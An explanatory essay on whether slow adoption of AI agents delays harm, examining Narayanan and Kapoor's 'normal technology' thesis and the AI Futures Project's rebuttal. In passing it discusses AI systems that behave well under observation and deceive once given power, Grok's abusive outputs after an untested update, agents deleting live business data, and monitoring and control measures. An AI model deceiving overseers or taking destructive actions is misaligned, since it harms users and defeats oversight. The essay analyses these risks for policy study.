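# Does Slow Adoption Delay Harm from AI Agents? The Normal-Technology Argument and Its Critics

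## What is slow diffusion, and why might it delay harm from AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools (running code, sending messages, making purchases) over many steps with little human input. A company can release a new agent to millions of people in a day, but most organisations do very little with it at first. Some ignore it, and others give it small jobs and check the results. Diffusion, the social process by which use of a technology spreads and people reorganise their work around it, is slower than release.

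Diffusion matters for safety because an agent can cause harm only if someone runs it. The argument is that if people adopt agents over decades, serious harm will also come gradually, giving governments and firms time to prepare. Critics reply that the least careful users will adopt agents without waiting for everyone else.

### The normal-technology essay

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be just as transformative. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that determines its own future. They expect its large economic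 and social effects to take decades to arrive, and people and institutions to shape those effects along the way. They present this as the median outcome, give no probabilities for it, and do not cover military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had warmed to their original essay after a disappointing model release had probably misunderstood it. Rapid change in how people and firms use AI would therefore refute their forecast, but a run of impressive new models would not by itself.

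### Four stages, and one coding agent

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from laboratory to society into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. A coding agent, a product that writes and tests software on a programmer's instructions, shows how the stages differ.

Invention is the development of new AI methods. Here it means large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, becoming good enough to write working code. Innovation is turning the method into a product, as when a company connects the model to a programmer's files and lets it run tests, read the errors and try again. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion includes everything that has to change as more of them adopt it. In a software firm, that might include who reviews the code, whom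 the firm hires and who answers for a fault after the software ships.

Each stage needs its own measure. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference pair methods with benchmarks (standard tests for models) and products with "uplift" studies, which look at how much a tool helps the people who work with it. Surveys track early use, and economic statistics track society's adaptation. A high benchmark score is good evidence of progress in methods but weak evidence that society has adapted.

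Programmers have taken up coding agents unusually fast. But in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put coding and debugging at only about a third of a software engineer's work before agents. Agents reduce the time spent on that third, but not the time spent finding out what customers need or understanding the finished code well enough to be accountable for it. Narayanan thinks both of these tasks may be growing. He said the last stage had hardly started across the economy.

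### Release is not diffusion, and "deployment" can mean either more or less

Release makes a capability available to users. It is the last step of innovation and takes only a moment. Adoption, in the words of the essay, "is about software use, not availability". Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

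Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant release has removed a wait that used to slow adoption. People who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s first had to wait for computers to get cheaper, and many practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor think that losing this wait "probably made diffusion slightly faster" and mostly made it feel faster, because people now have to decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of it. The loss may matter more for harm, because high prices and missing equipment held back reckless users along with careful ones, and a free or cheap agent is available to both.

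In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use "deployment" in two senses. When they write that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", they mean putting AI to work in the world. When they later warn that "deployment is not diffusion", they mean making AI available. A reader who applies the second sense to the statement about risk will conclude that danger arrives as soon as a company releases a model, which Narayanan and Kapoor plainly do not believe. A reader could just as easily conclude that risk waits until all of society has adapted, but the statement does not support that either.

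Here, "release" means making an agent available, and the "deployer" is whoever puts it to work and decides what it may do. Diffusion requires a great many deployers, though one is enough to put an agent to work.

### What slows diffusion down

The first reason the essay gives for slow diffusion is safety. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores and insurance pricing. Most used simple regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hold back from methods they cannot easily inspect when mistakes could have serious consequences, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often require them to.

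Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. According to the figures in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, only 12% of its alerts were right. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so it was partly predicting sepsis that someone had already noticed.

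Epic's sepsis prediction tool is awkward evidence that safety slows adoption. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that hundreds of US hospitals installed the 2018 version, and that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic released a better version in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025. By then the new version had reached 731 hospitals, though no one had published a test of it across several outside health systems. Wong and colleagues ran that test on 227,091 hospital visits, with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the visits it flagged, depending on the site, involved sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the original failure on the difficulty of checking complex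 models, but the 2018 version was a form of logistic regression, from the same family as the simple methods they describe as the cautious norm. Adopters do seem to be cautious in consequential settings, but with large exceptions.

The gap between capability and reliability is the reason for slow diffusion most relevant to agents. Capability is what a system can do on a good run, and reliability is whether it does so every time. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of learning on real roads only as far as safety allowed.

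Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to measure this gap. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They measured consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate, and averaging over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

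In his keynote, Narayanan shows why consistency matters by comparing two hypothetical agents that are both 70% accurate, and so get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. One solves the same 70% of tasks every time, so its consistency is 1 and a firm can safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing any task, so its consistency is 0.16 and a firm can't confidently give it any of them.

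Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but by Narayanan's account overall reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. Almost all of the improvement came on the customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, since a person checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. If it did ten tasks a day unattended, it would fail about once a day.

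The overall score leaves out safety, meaning how often an agent breaks the rules and how much damage results, because Rabanser and colleagues did not want an average to hide rare disasters. Recent models did much better on safety, breaking the rules far less often. Unreliability gives sensible deployers a reason to wait, but it also makes each use more dangerous for those who go ahead anyway.

Tacit knowledge slows adoption further, because much of what an organisation's staff know isn't written down. An agent that handles refunds well at one shop may miss the unwritten exceptions at the next. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that developers and users will have to work out many applications sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy concerns limit how much each firm or sector can learn from the others.

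The need to reorganise work also slows diffusion, and the standard example is the electric factory. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

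In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long central shaft that drove the machines. Owners who first bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shafting, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then be built on a single storey with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Output per unit of labour and capital in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This is why the essay claims that the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in the productivity statistics.

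But much of David and Wright's explanation for the delay is financial. Scrapping a steam-era plant that still worked was unprofitable, and electricity did not become much cheaper until after 1914. A firm that starts using an AI agent does not have to replace a building. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that reorganisation is slow, but weaker evidence that it takes any particular number of decades.

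### Onset and magnitude

The factory figures also measure only productivity. A badly wired motor could kill a worker in the first factory that bought one, long before the figures changed. Anyone who argues that slow diffusion delays harm has to specify which feature of the harm would be delayed.

Onset is the date of the first harm at or above a stated severity. Magnitude is the total harm over a stated period. With cars, onset might be the date of the first accident, and magnitude the number of road deaths in a year. The first accident needed only one car, while yearly deaths depend on how many people drive, how far they drive, seat belts, road design and the speed of ambulances. In a country where cars spread slowly, the first accident might come no later than in other countries, but fewer people would die on the roads each year for a long while, and engineers would have longer to develop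 the seat belt.

The severity of harm that a claim specifies also matters. The first hundred-car pile-up happened later than the first road death because it required many more cars on the road.

For AI agents, this leaves two questions. Does slow diffusion delay the first serious harm, or does the timing depend on whichever deployers adopt agents fastest and check them least? And once harm has begun, how much does slow diffusion limit the total?

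## What do the authors claim about when harm arrives?

Narayanan and Kapoor never set out, in one place, an argument that slow diffusion delays harm. Readers have assembled it from different parts of their work. An article in Quartz, for example, explains their view through the printing press, electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades in ways that "gave societies time to respond". Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

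1. AI does harm when somebody puts it to work, not when a company builds it.
2. Organisations are slow to put AI to work on consequential tasks, because a system must first prove reliable on lesser ones.
3. In the meantime, regulators, firms and other institutions adapt.
4. Serious harm therefore arrives gradually enough for society to respond.

The first three steps all have some basis in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, but the essay's claims are too weak to support the conclusion.

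### Harm comes from use, but use can start at once

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Their September 2025 guide drops the word "primarily". That qualification turned out to matter, since Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test their models.

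Even without that exception, the first step causes no delay, because customers can start using an agent the day it comes out. The argument for a delay therefore depends on people holding back.

### Who insists on the earlier tests?

The idea that a system must prove itself first comes from the essay's discussion of misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. The standard thought experiment is the paperclip maximiser, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that long before anyone let a system near consequential decisions, "it would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". A system that took its orders so literally would fail in those contexts. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it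 broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They call this path to consequential decisions "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

It fairly describes careful organisations, but some of the authors' own examples are of careless ones. Later in the same essay they mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently because the city had tested it too little, and they call many of the US Department of Government Efficiency's uses of AI dubious. Some hospitals also installed Epic's sepsis tool without testing it on their own patients.

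Elsewhere Narayanan and Kapoor make a more modest prediction, that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". That can be true even if many people break the norm. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan similarly said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. But this is a judgement about what works, and a firm can still try for all three. In the same talk he said that many companies had rushed to automate business processes with agents and were now discovering the costs, including legal liability when an agent deletes a business's live data.

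### Institutions may adapt late, or not at all

On adaptation, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly say what ought to happen. When AI finds new consequential uses, they write, "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in the US stock market in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Institutions responded only after the crash, with new curbs on trading such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

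They also do not assume that institutions use their time well. They point out that society has had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport, and that in the early decades of the car nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's job. They say slow regulation would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does now. Their example of institutional slowness in the guide is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

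Slow-moving institutions are one reason to expect slow diffusion, but their slowness also weakens the reconstructed argument, because the same institutions have to write the rules, train the inspectors and settle who is liable. If they are slow at everything, they delay the safeguards along with the technology. Whether society gains any time depends on which of the two they delay more, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate which.

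### Diffusion in the five kinds of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor sort AI risks into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic harms. Their argument relies on slow diffusion much more for some of these risks than for others.

For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on incentives and engineering. They want developers and deployers to bear the main responsibility, expect the market to give most of them a good enough reason to be careful, and would use safety regulation to fill the gaps. The engineering is what they call control, meaning limits that people place on a system from outside. An operator might give an agent access only to the files its task requires, make its actions reversible, or set up a monitor that alerts a person when something looks wrong. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to make the system's own behaviour match what people intend. Control works the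 same way however many firms use agents, though slow adoption helps a little by giving engineers longer to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that their optimism might not hold for a giant deployer, or for an obscure one whose agent escapes.

Narayanan and Kapoor define an arms race as a competition in which companies or countries deploy more and more powerful AI with too little oversight, so that riskier competitors beat safer ones. They think such races are common and can be fixed. US garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat operators all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their encouraging modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded conservatively, leads the market. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. They believe safety caused these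 differences in success. They may be right, but Cruise and Uber had already put their cars on the road before they faced these consequences. The two cases are therefore decent evidence that markets and regulators stop reckless companies, but weak evidence that they do so before anyone is harmed.

Slow diffusion matters in the arms-race argument because regulators need time to step in. They can fail even when they have that time, as they did with social media. It was hard to trace harm to any one product, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

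Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse does not depend on slow diffusion, and would be just as strong if everyone adopted AI tomorrow. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an employee a message designed to steal passwords. The attacker might use AI to scan social media for personal details, pick a target and write the email. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, since only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. They conclude that the main defences have to be where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would put the defences where people buy materials.

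The earlier tests address only one kind of misalignment. An AI that misreads its instructions will probably misread them in small tasks too, but one that behaves well under observation and badly once it has power would pass every test until then. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and they note that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", say that AI will also make it easier to detect, and rely on the same outside defences that they recommend against misuse. A long period in minor jobs does give people more chances to catch a deceptive system, but how many more depends on how well it hides, which has nothing to do with the speed of diffusion.

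Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks such as job losses, growing inequality, concentration of power and the erosion of trust become far more important than catastrophic ones. It is odd that they take little comfort from slow diffusion here, since these harms mostly need a great many users and slow diffusion should delay them more than any other kind. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation even though machines spread gradually. They liken this shift of focus to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which come from an open AI takeover, and accumulative risks, which build up over time. Accumulative harm hardly has a starting point, and slow diffusion mainly affects how much of it occurs each year.

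### Control carries the safety case

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (9 September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their framework has one set of implications for the economy and another for safety. On the economy, they hold that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. On safety, their main claim is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, that this needs no scientific breakthrough, and that "it doesn't even seem particularly hard". The two sets of arguments "don't overlap much", so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other.

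So evidence of slow adoption, however good, supports their economic forecast but does little to support their safety case, which depends on whether control methods work and whether deployers use them. A sceptic about safety could accept that most firms will take twenty years to reorganise around AI and still ask what happens at a firm that gives an agent its passwords this week.

Narayanan had already separated the two questions in a public talk at the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*. The talk's outline lists how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold and, two items later, how well prepared people are for catastrophic risks.

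Still, they caused some of the confusion themselves. Earlier in the guide, they sum up their thesis as one long causal chain from capability to impact, with both benefits and risks at the far end. They give the chain's length as their reason not to "fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop. A reader who stopped there could fairly conclude that whatever slows the benefits also slows the harm.

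### Attackers do not wait for organisations

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted half of the framework, much as the guide said a reader could. He agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he expected it to become dangerous quickly in many new areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explained that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on society's ability to build up its defences and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. In their plainest statement about the timing of harm, they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.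 A criminal doesn't have to satisfy a compliance department or retrain staff, so the four-step argument does not apply to deliberate attacks.

They defend their optimism about misuse with the history of software security. For years, tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks it, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them. But defenders benefited more, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems, and software became safer as a result.

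Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this history includes a bad period. When malicious programs first began to spread across the internet by themselves, attackers briefly had a huge advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They do not expect the AI transition to be "smooth by default" either, and they say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also think that the models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones that companies keep to themselves. So they expect economic change to take decades, but they expect attackers to have new capabilities within months.

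Slow diffusion may make things worse for those with weak defenses. A hospital that wants to use AI to find the holes in its own network has to get through budgets, procurement and training, all of which its attacker skips. Biological attacks, by contrast, take time however fast AI spreads, because the attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn skills that nobody has written down.

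The exemption in the reply covers only people who intend harm. Kapoor and Narayanan do not discuss well-meaning deployers who are in a hurry and can skip the committee meetings just as easily.

### The adoption rate as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the adoption rate of new applications would remain "a key metric to track". In the original essay's section on arms races, they said that safety regulation might be harder for AI if people adopted it so fast that regulators could not intervene until it was too late. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way. They thought the reason might be the slow loop in which developers build a product, learn from its use and improve it.

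In the guide they applied something like this test to medicine. The American Medical Association had reported that a majority of doctors were using AI, but that figure included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, since an unreliable assistant can still help to catch mistakes. They credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with preventing "widespread irresponsible use".

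The survey is reasonable evidence that doctors as a group were careful in 2024, but it could not have detected an individual doctor who did whatever the chatbot suggested. So an adoption rate can give warning of widespread harm, but not of the first serious accident.

It is also unclear what result would fail the test, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how fast adoption must be to count as rapid or which tasks are consequential. For instance, programmers' quick adoption of coding agents might count if they are building a hospital's records system but not if they are building a mobile game.

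### Slowness as a choice

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026. They founded it on four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that managing the risks will take many kinds of defence, including alignment, with resilience (the capacity to withstand and recover from harm) at the centre. As in the guide, the claim about pace concerns social transformation, and the claim about risk concerns defences.

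The announcement also comes close to the popular reading in one sentence: "Slowing the pace of change", Kapoor and colleagues write, "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts." The sentence appears in a passage about people who try to protect existing professions and organisations by limiting adoption through regulation, professional norms and political pressure, so it refers to deliberate slowing. Kapoor and colleagues then warn that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, and give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They do not say that natural delays in adoption will delay the first serious harm.

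Narayanan had also treated slow adoption as a goal in his keynote. He said that people have a say in how they put AI to work and that the process will unfold over decades, but that "this is not guaranteed" and was the future he wanted to work towards.

### The timing claims, and what readers have added

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's economic and social transformation will take decades. They expect most organisations to be slow to trust AI with consequential tasks, but say that if adoption were rapid, regulators might act too late. They also expect agents' misbehaviour to become public well before agents cause serious harm. In 2026 they cited that year's incidents, which followed this order, in support of what they call their continuity hypothesis. They rarely commit to a date, but when the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast progress to superintelligence, asked them what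 the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025.

Except for the claim about the order of events, these are all about typical organisations or society as a whole. They bear on how much harm occurs and how long people have to limit it.

Readers have inferred that slow diffusion guarantees a safe period before the first serious harm and gives advance notice of what that harm will be. Narayanan and Kapoor have said nearly the opposite about advance notice. They observe in the guide that some harmful effects of chatbots, such as the delusions now being called "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. They say nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if capabilities stop improving.

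Some critics have also overstated Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues against six theses. One is that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor do believe. Another is that nobody should prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. This overstates their view, since they call for action now to make society more resilient, though they do decline to plan for a world beyond the one they describe. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes a fairer objection, that they jump from gradual impacts to the idea that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this continuity is an assumption, which they will hold until they see specific evidence against it.

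"AI as Normal Technology" comes closest to saying that slow adoption prevents the first serious harm in its passage about the paperclip robot. There, adoption itself is the safeguard, because no one gives a system important work until it has done minor work properly. This would delay the first serious harm only if every deployer with important work to hand over insisted on that condition.

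## Can a few permissive deployers bring harm forward?

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that every deployer will be cautious. In their 2025 reply, they wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking only at the most conservative actors, and that "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". For harm, the aggressive actors who matter are permissive deployers, the people or organisations that give agents broad access with few checks, well before this is typical. The reply contains plenty of evidence of hasty adoption, but nearly all of it concerns chatbots, which answer questions, rather than agents, which take actions.

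### Grok, the professions and the tariffs

In July 2025 xAI released an untested update to Grok, the chatbot it runs on the social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse, including a graphic description of raping its parent company's chief executive. The group began writing two days later. xAI briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and by the group's account millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group also uses the episode to argue against the paperclip robot scenario. Grok's instructions told it to avoid political correctness, and apparently nobody had checked whether it would take that too literally.

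Grok is good evidence that a large company will skip the earlier tests. Slow diffusion gave no protection either, because X's users did not have to install anything or change how they worked. But a chatbot that can only post text can do limited damage, and xAI could switch it off within hours.

Professionals can now use AI without waiting for their employers. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay the vendor, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. Alexander and colleagues call the evidence from such tools a relic of the 2010s, and it does leave out individual adoption, because no one could adopt those tools alone. A doctor can now open ChatGPT between patients. Alexander and colleagues cite one study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to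 79% in a year.

This is strong evidence that individuals can get around slow institutions, but weaker evidence that they hand over control to AI. In both professions a person reads the chatbot's answer and decides what to do with it, and if a lawyer files an invented case, the judge and the other side can look it up. An agent with permission to send, pay or delete may act without anyone checking its decision first. The group may also overestimate how careful institutions are. It says that even the most aggressive hospital is probably careful because it is still a hospital, though the spread of Epic's sepsis tool suggests otherwise.

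The tariff example has much higher stakes but much weaker evidence. The day the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on other countries. The arithmetic made little sense, but four popular AI models suggested the same method when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI but didn't say who had done the calculation. The matching answers are weak evidence, since an official and a chatbot could have picked up the same crude formula from the same sources.

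The tariff example works better as a point about measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander and colleagues answer that hours are a poor guide to importance, because a staffer could have got the tariff rates in a single session. Hours are also a poor guide to harm, since an agent can delete a company's records in seconds.

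### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence about the most aggressive actors runs together at least three claims, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

A single case is enough to show that permissive deployers exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor give several. Besides the New York chatbot, they mention an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of messages. They also mention Google's Gemini image generator, which seemingly nobody had tested on historical figures. They add that these uses were fortunately not very consequential. Both sides therefore accept that careless deployers exist but disagree about the stakes.

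The argument also assumes that permissive deployers act early, which requires careless and early deployers to be largely the same people. That isn't guaranteed. Waymo started early and was careful, while a family firm that buys its first agent in 2032 may give it every password the firm has. Still, deployers who skip testing, training and approval will start sooner, so carelessness and early adoption should go together more often than not. The figures for lawyers show that they moved quickly, but not how carefully anyone checked the output.

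The most important claim is that permissive deployers determine when harm begins. For this to be true, a single careless deployer would have to be able to cause harm of the severity in question, and do so before any of the far more numerous careful deployers had an accident and without being stopped by someone else's defences, such as a bank's fraud checks. Deleting a company's live database easily meets these conditions, but bringing down a national power grid might not, because few deployers have access that reaches so far. How much earlier the first incident would happen depends on the size of the permissive group and how risky each member is.

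Taken literally, though, Alexander and colleagues' claim is about the speed of adoption, and it is too strong. If a tenth of firms used agents for everything in 2026 and the rest waited until 2046, adoption would begin in 2026 but would not become general until 2046. The early firms would set the pace for everyone only if they forced the others to follow. In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), Steve Newman describes how that might happen. Nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might out-compete more cautious organisations. He notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to limit the pace anyway.

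### 76% of doctors, or 12%?

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer the reply point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us", that they would probably end up talking past Alexander in turn, and that they would rather hold moderated conversations. Their answer on permissive use is therefore limited to arguments in the original essay and a few paragraphs in the guide, where they argue that adoption statistics exaggerate risky use.

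The main example is medicine, where the two sides cite very different figures. The AI Futures Project reports that 76% of doctors use ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, while the guide reports that about 12% ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures measure different things. "Clinical decision-making" could include checking a treatment plan, looking up a drug or thinking through an odd symptom, and a doctor who had done any of these once might say yes. The 12% covers only one type of use in the American Medical Association's survey, so a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan would count towards the 76% but perhaps not towards the 12%.

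The surveys also sampled different doctors, and the AI Futures Project does not describe the ones behind its 76% figure, so that figure deserves less confidence. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thought it felt right, but that is one doctor's impression, from a place where people adopt new software unusually early.

The two sides hardly disagree about what doctors do. Alexander and his colleagues often give an AI a treatment plan and ask it to point out any red flags, which is the kind of error-checking that Narayanan and Kapoor consider sensible. The AI Futures Project stresses that this happened without hospitals deciding anything. That can be true even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, doctors still know the difference between getting help and delegating their decisions.

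Neither figure measures the share of doctors who do whatever the chatbot suggests, which is the number needed to estimate when the first harm will occur. Even a tiny share could matter. The United States has roughly a million doctors, so 12% is about 120,000. If one in a thousand of those followed the chatbot blindly, there would be 120 reckless doctors, even though the profession's typical use was mundane. Each could hurt only their own patients, so a similarly small share of reckless users is more worrying when the software can act on thousands of accounts at once. Surveys of professions also leave out people who belong to none, such as a hobbyist running an agent on a home computer.

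### Liability needs someone to hold liable

Malpractice law and professional codes apply to individuals as well as hospitals, so a doctor who uses ChatGPT without asking anyone is still bound by them. This is a weakness in the AI Futures Project's argument, which equates bypassing an institution with escaping restraint. Lawyers who cite invented cases have to admit it in public, and other lawyers hear about it and presumably become more careful.

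But the penalty comes after the mistake, so it prevents a first harm only if people foresee the penalty and care about it. It is also weaker outside the licensed professions. The reply mentions Reddit users who tell each other to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT. A patient who does that has no licence to lose, and neither does an official who asks a chatbot for tariff rates. A start-up with no assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, and an anonymous operator may never be sued. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that the safeguards in medicine prevent widespread irresponsible use, which is plausible but leaves room for irresponsible use on a smaller scale.

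### Do reckless firms lose?

The original essay's self-driving comparison included Tesla as well as Waymo, Cruise and Uber. Narayanan and Kapoor described Tesla as another aggressive company, which critics often accused of using its customers as beta testers. In April 2025, they wrote that it was not yet clear how much this attitude would hurt the company.

Tesla's Cybercabs were still on the road in November 2026 despite their crashes. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight in the two months since the company launched its driverless Cybercab service. But according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (2026), the four crashes during driverless taxi work happened at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver.

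People have died in crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a driver is supposed to keep watch. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes in the United States. The systems were reportedly switched on, but that does not show that they caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to learn more. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a better overall record than human drivers for Waymo, the more careful company, with Austin as an exception.

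Crash counts without distances driven do not allow a fair comparison of Tesla with Waymo, but they are relevant to the claim that reckless firms lose. Two of the three aggressive companies have dropped out, and the third, Tesla, was launching a new service about a year and a half after the essay. The market may still punish Tesla, but too late to prevent these crashes.

Uber lost its self-driving business partly because of poor safety, but *Lab vs. Life* uses it as the model of a company that gets ahead by disregarding the law. The difference may be that everyone can see when a car hits a pedestrian and whose car it was, whereas months may pass before anyone traces a customer list leaked by an agent. A hobbyist or a criminal also has no customers to lose.

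Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. But they also write that if a person has to approve every action, either the person will stop checking properly or the product will lose out to a less safe competitor. They therefore favour monitoring and other methods that interrupt the work less.

Firms also have to notice that an AI tool is doing badly before they can drop it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project said of a similar finding that if AI spreads this fast while making people less productive, useful AI will spread even faster.

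### AI labs, governments and armed forces

Alexander and colleagues admit that AI will take longer to spread through industry, especially where it needs robots or rebuilt factories. They think this matters little, because the most important adopters in their scenario are the AI labs, the government and the military. Unlike the argument about doctors and Grok, this one depends on how much power an adopter has and doesn't require the adopter to be unusually careless.

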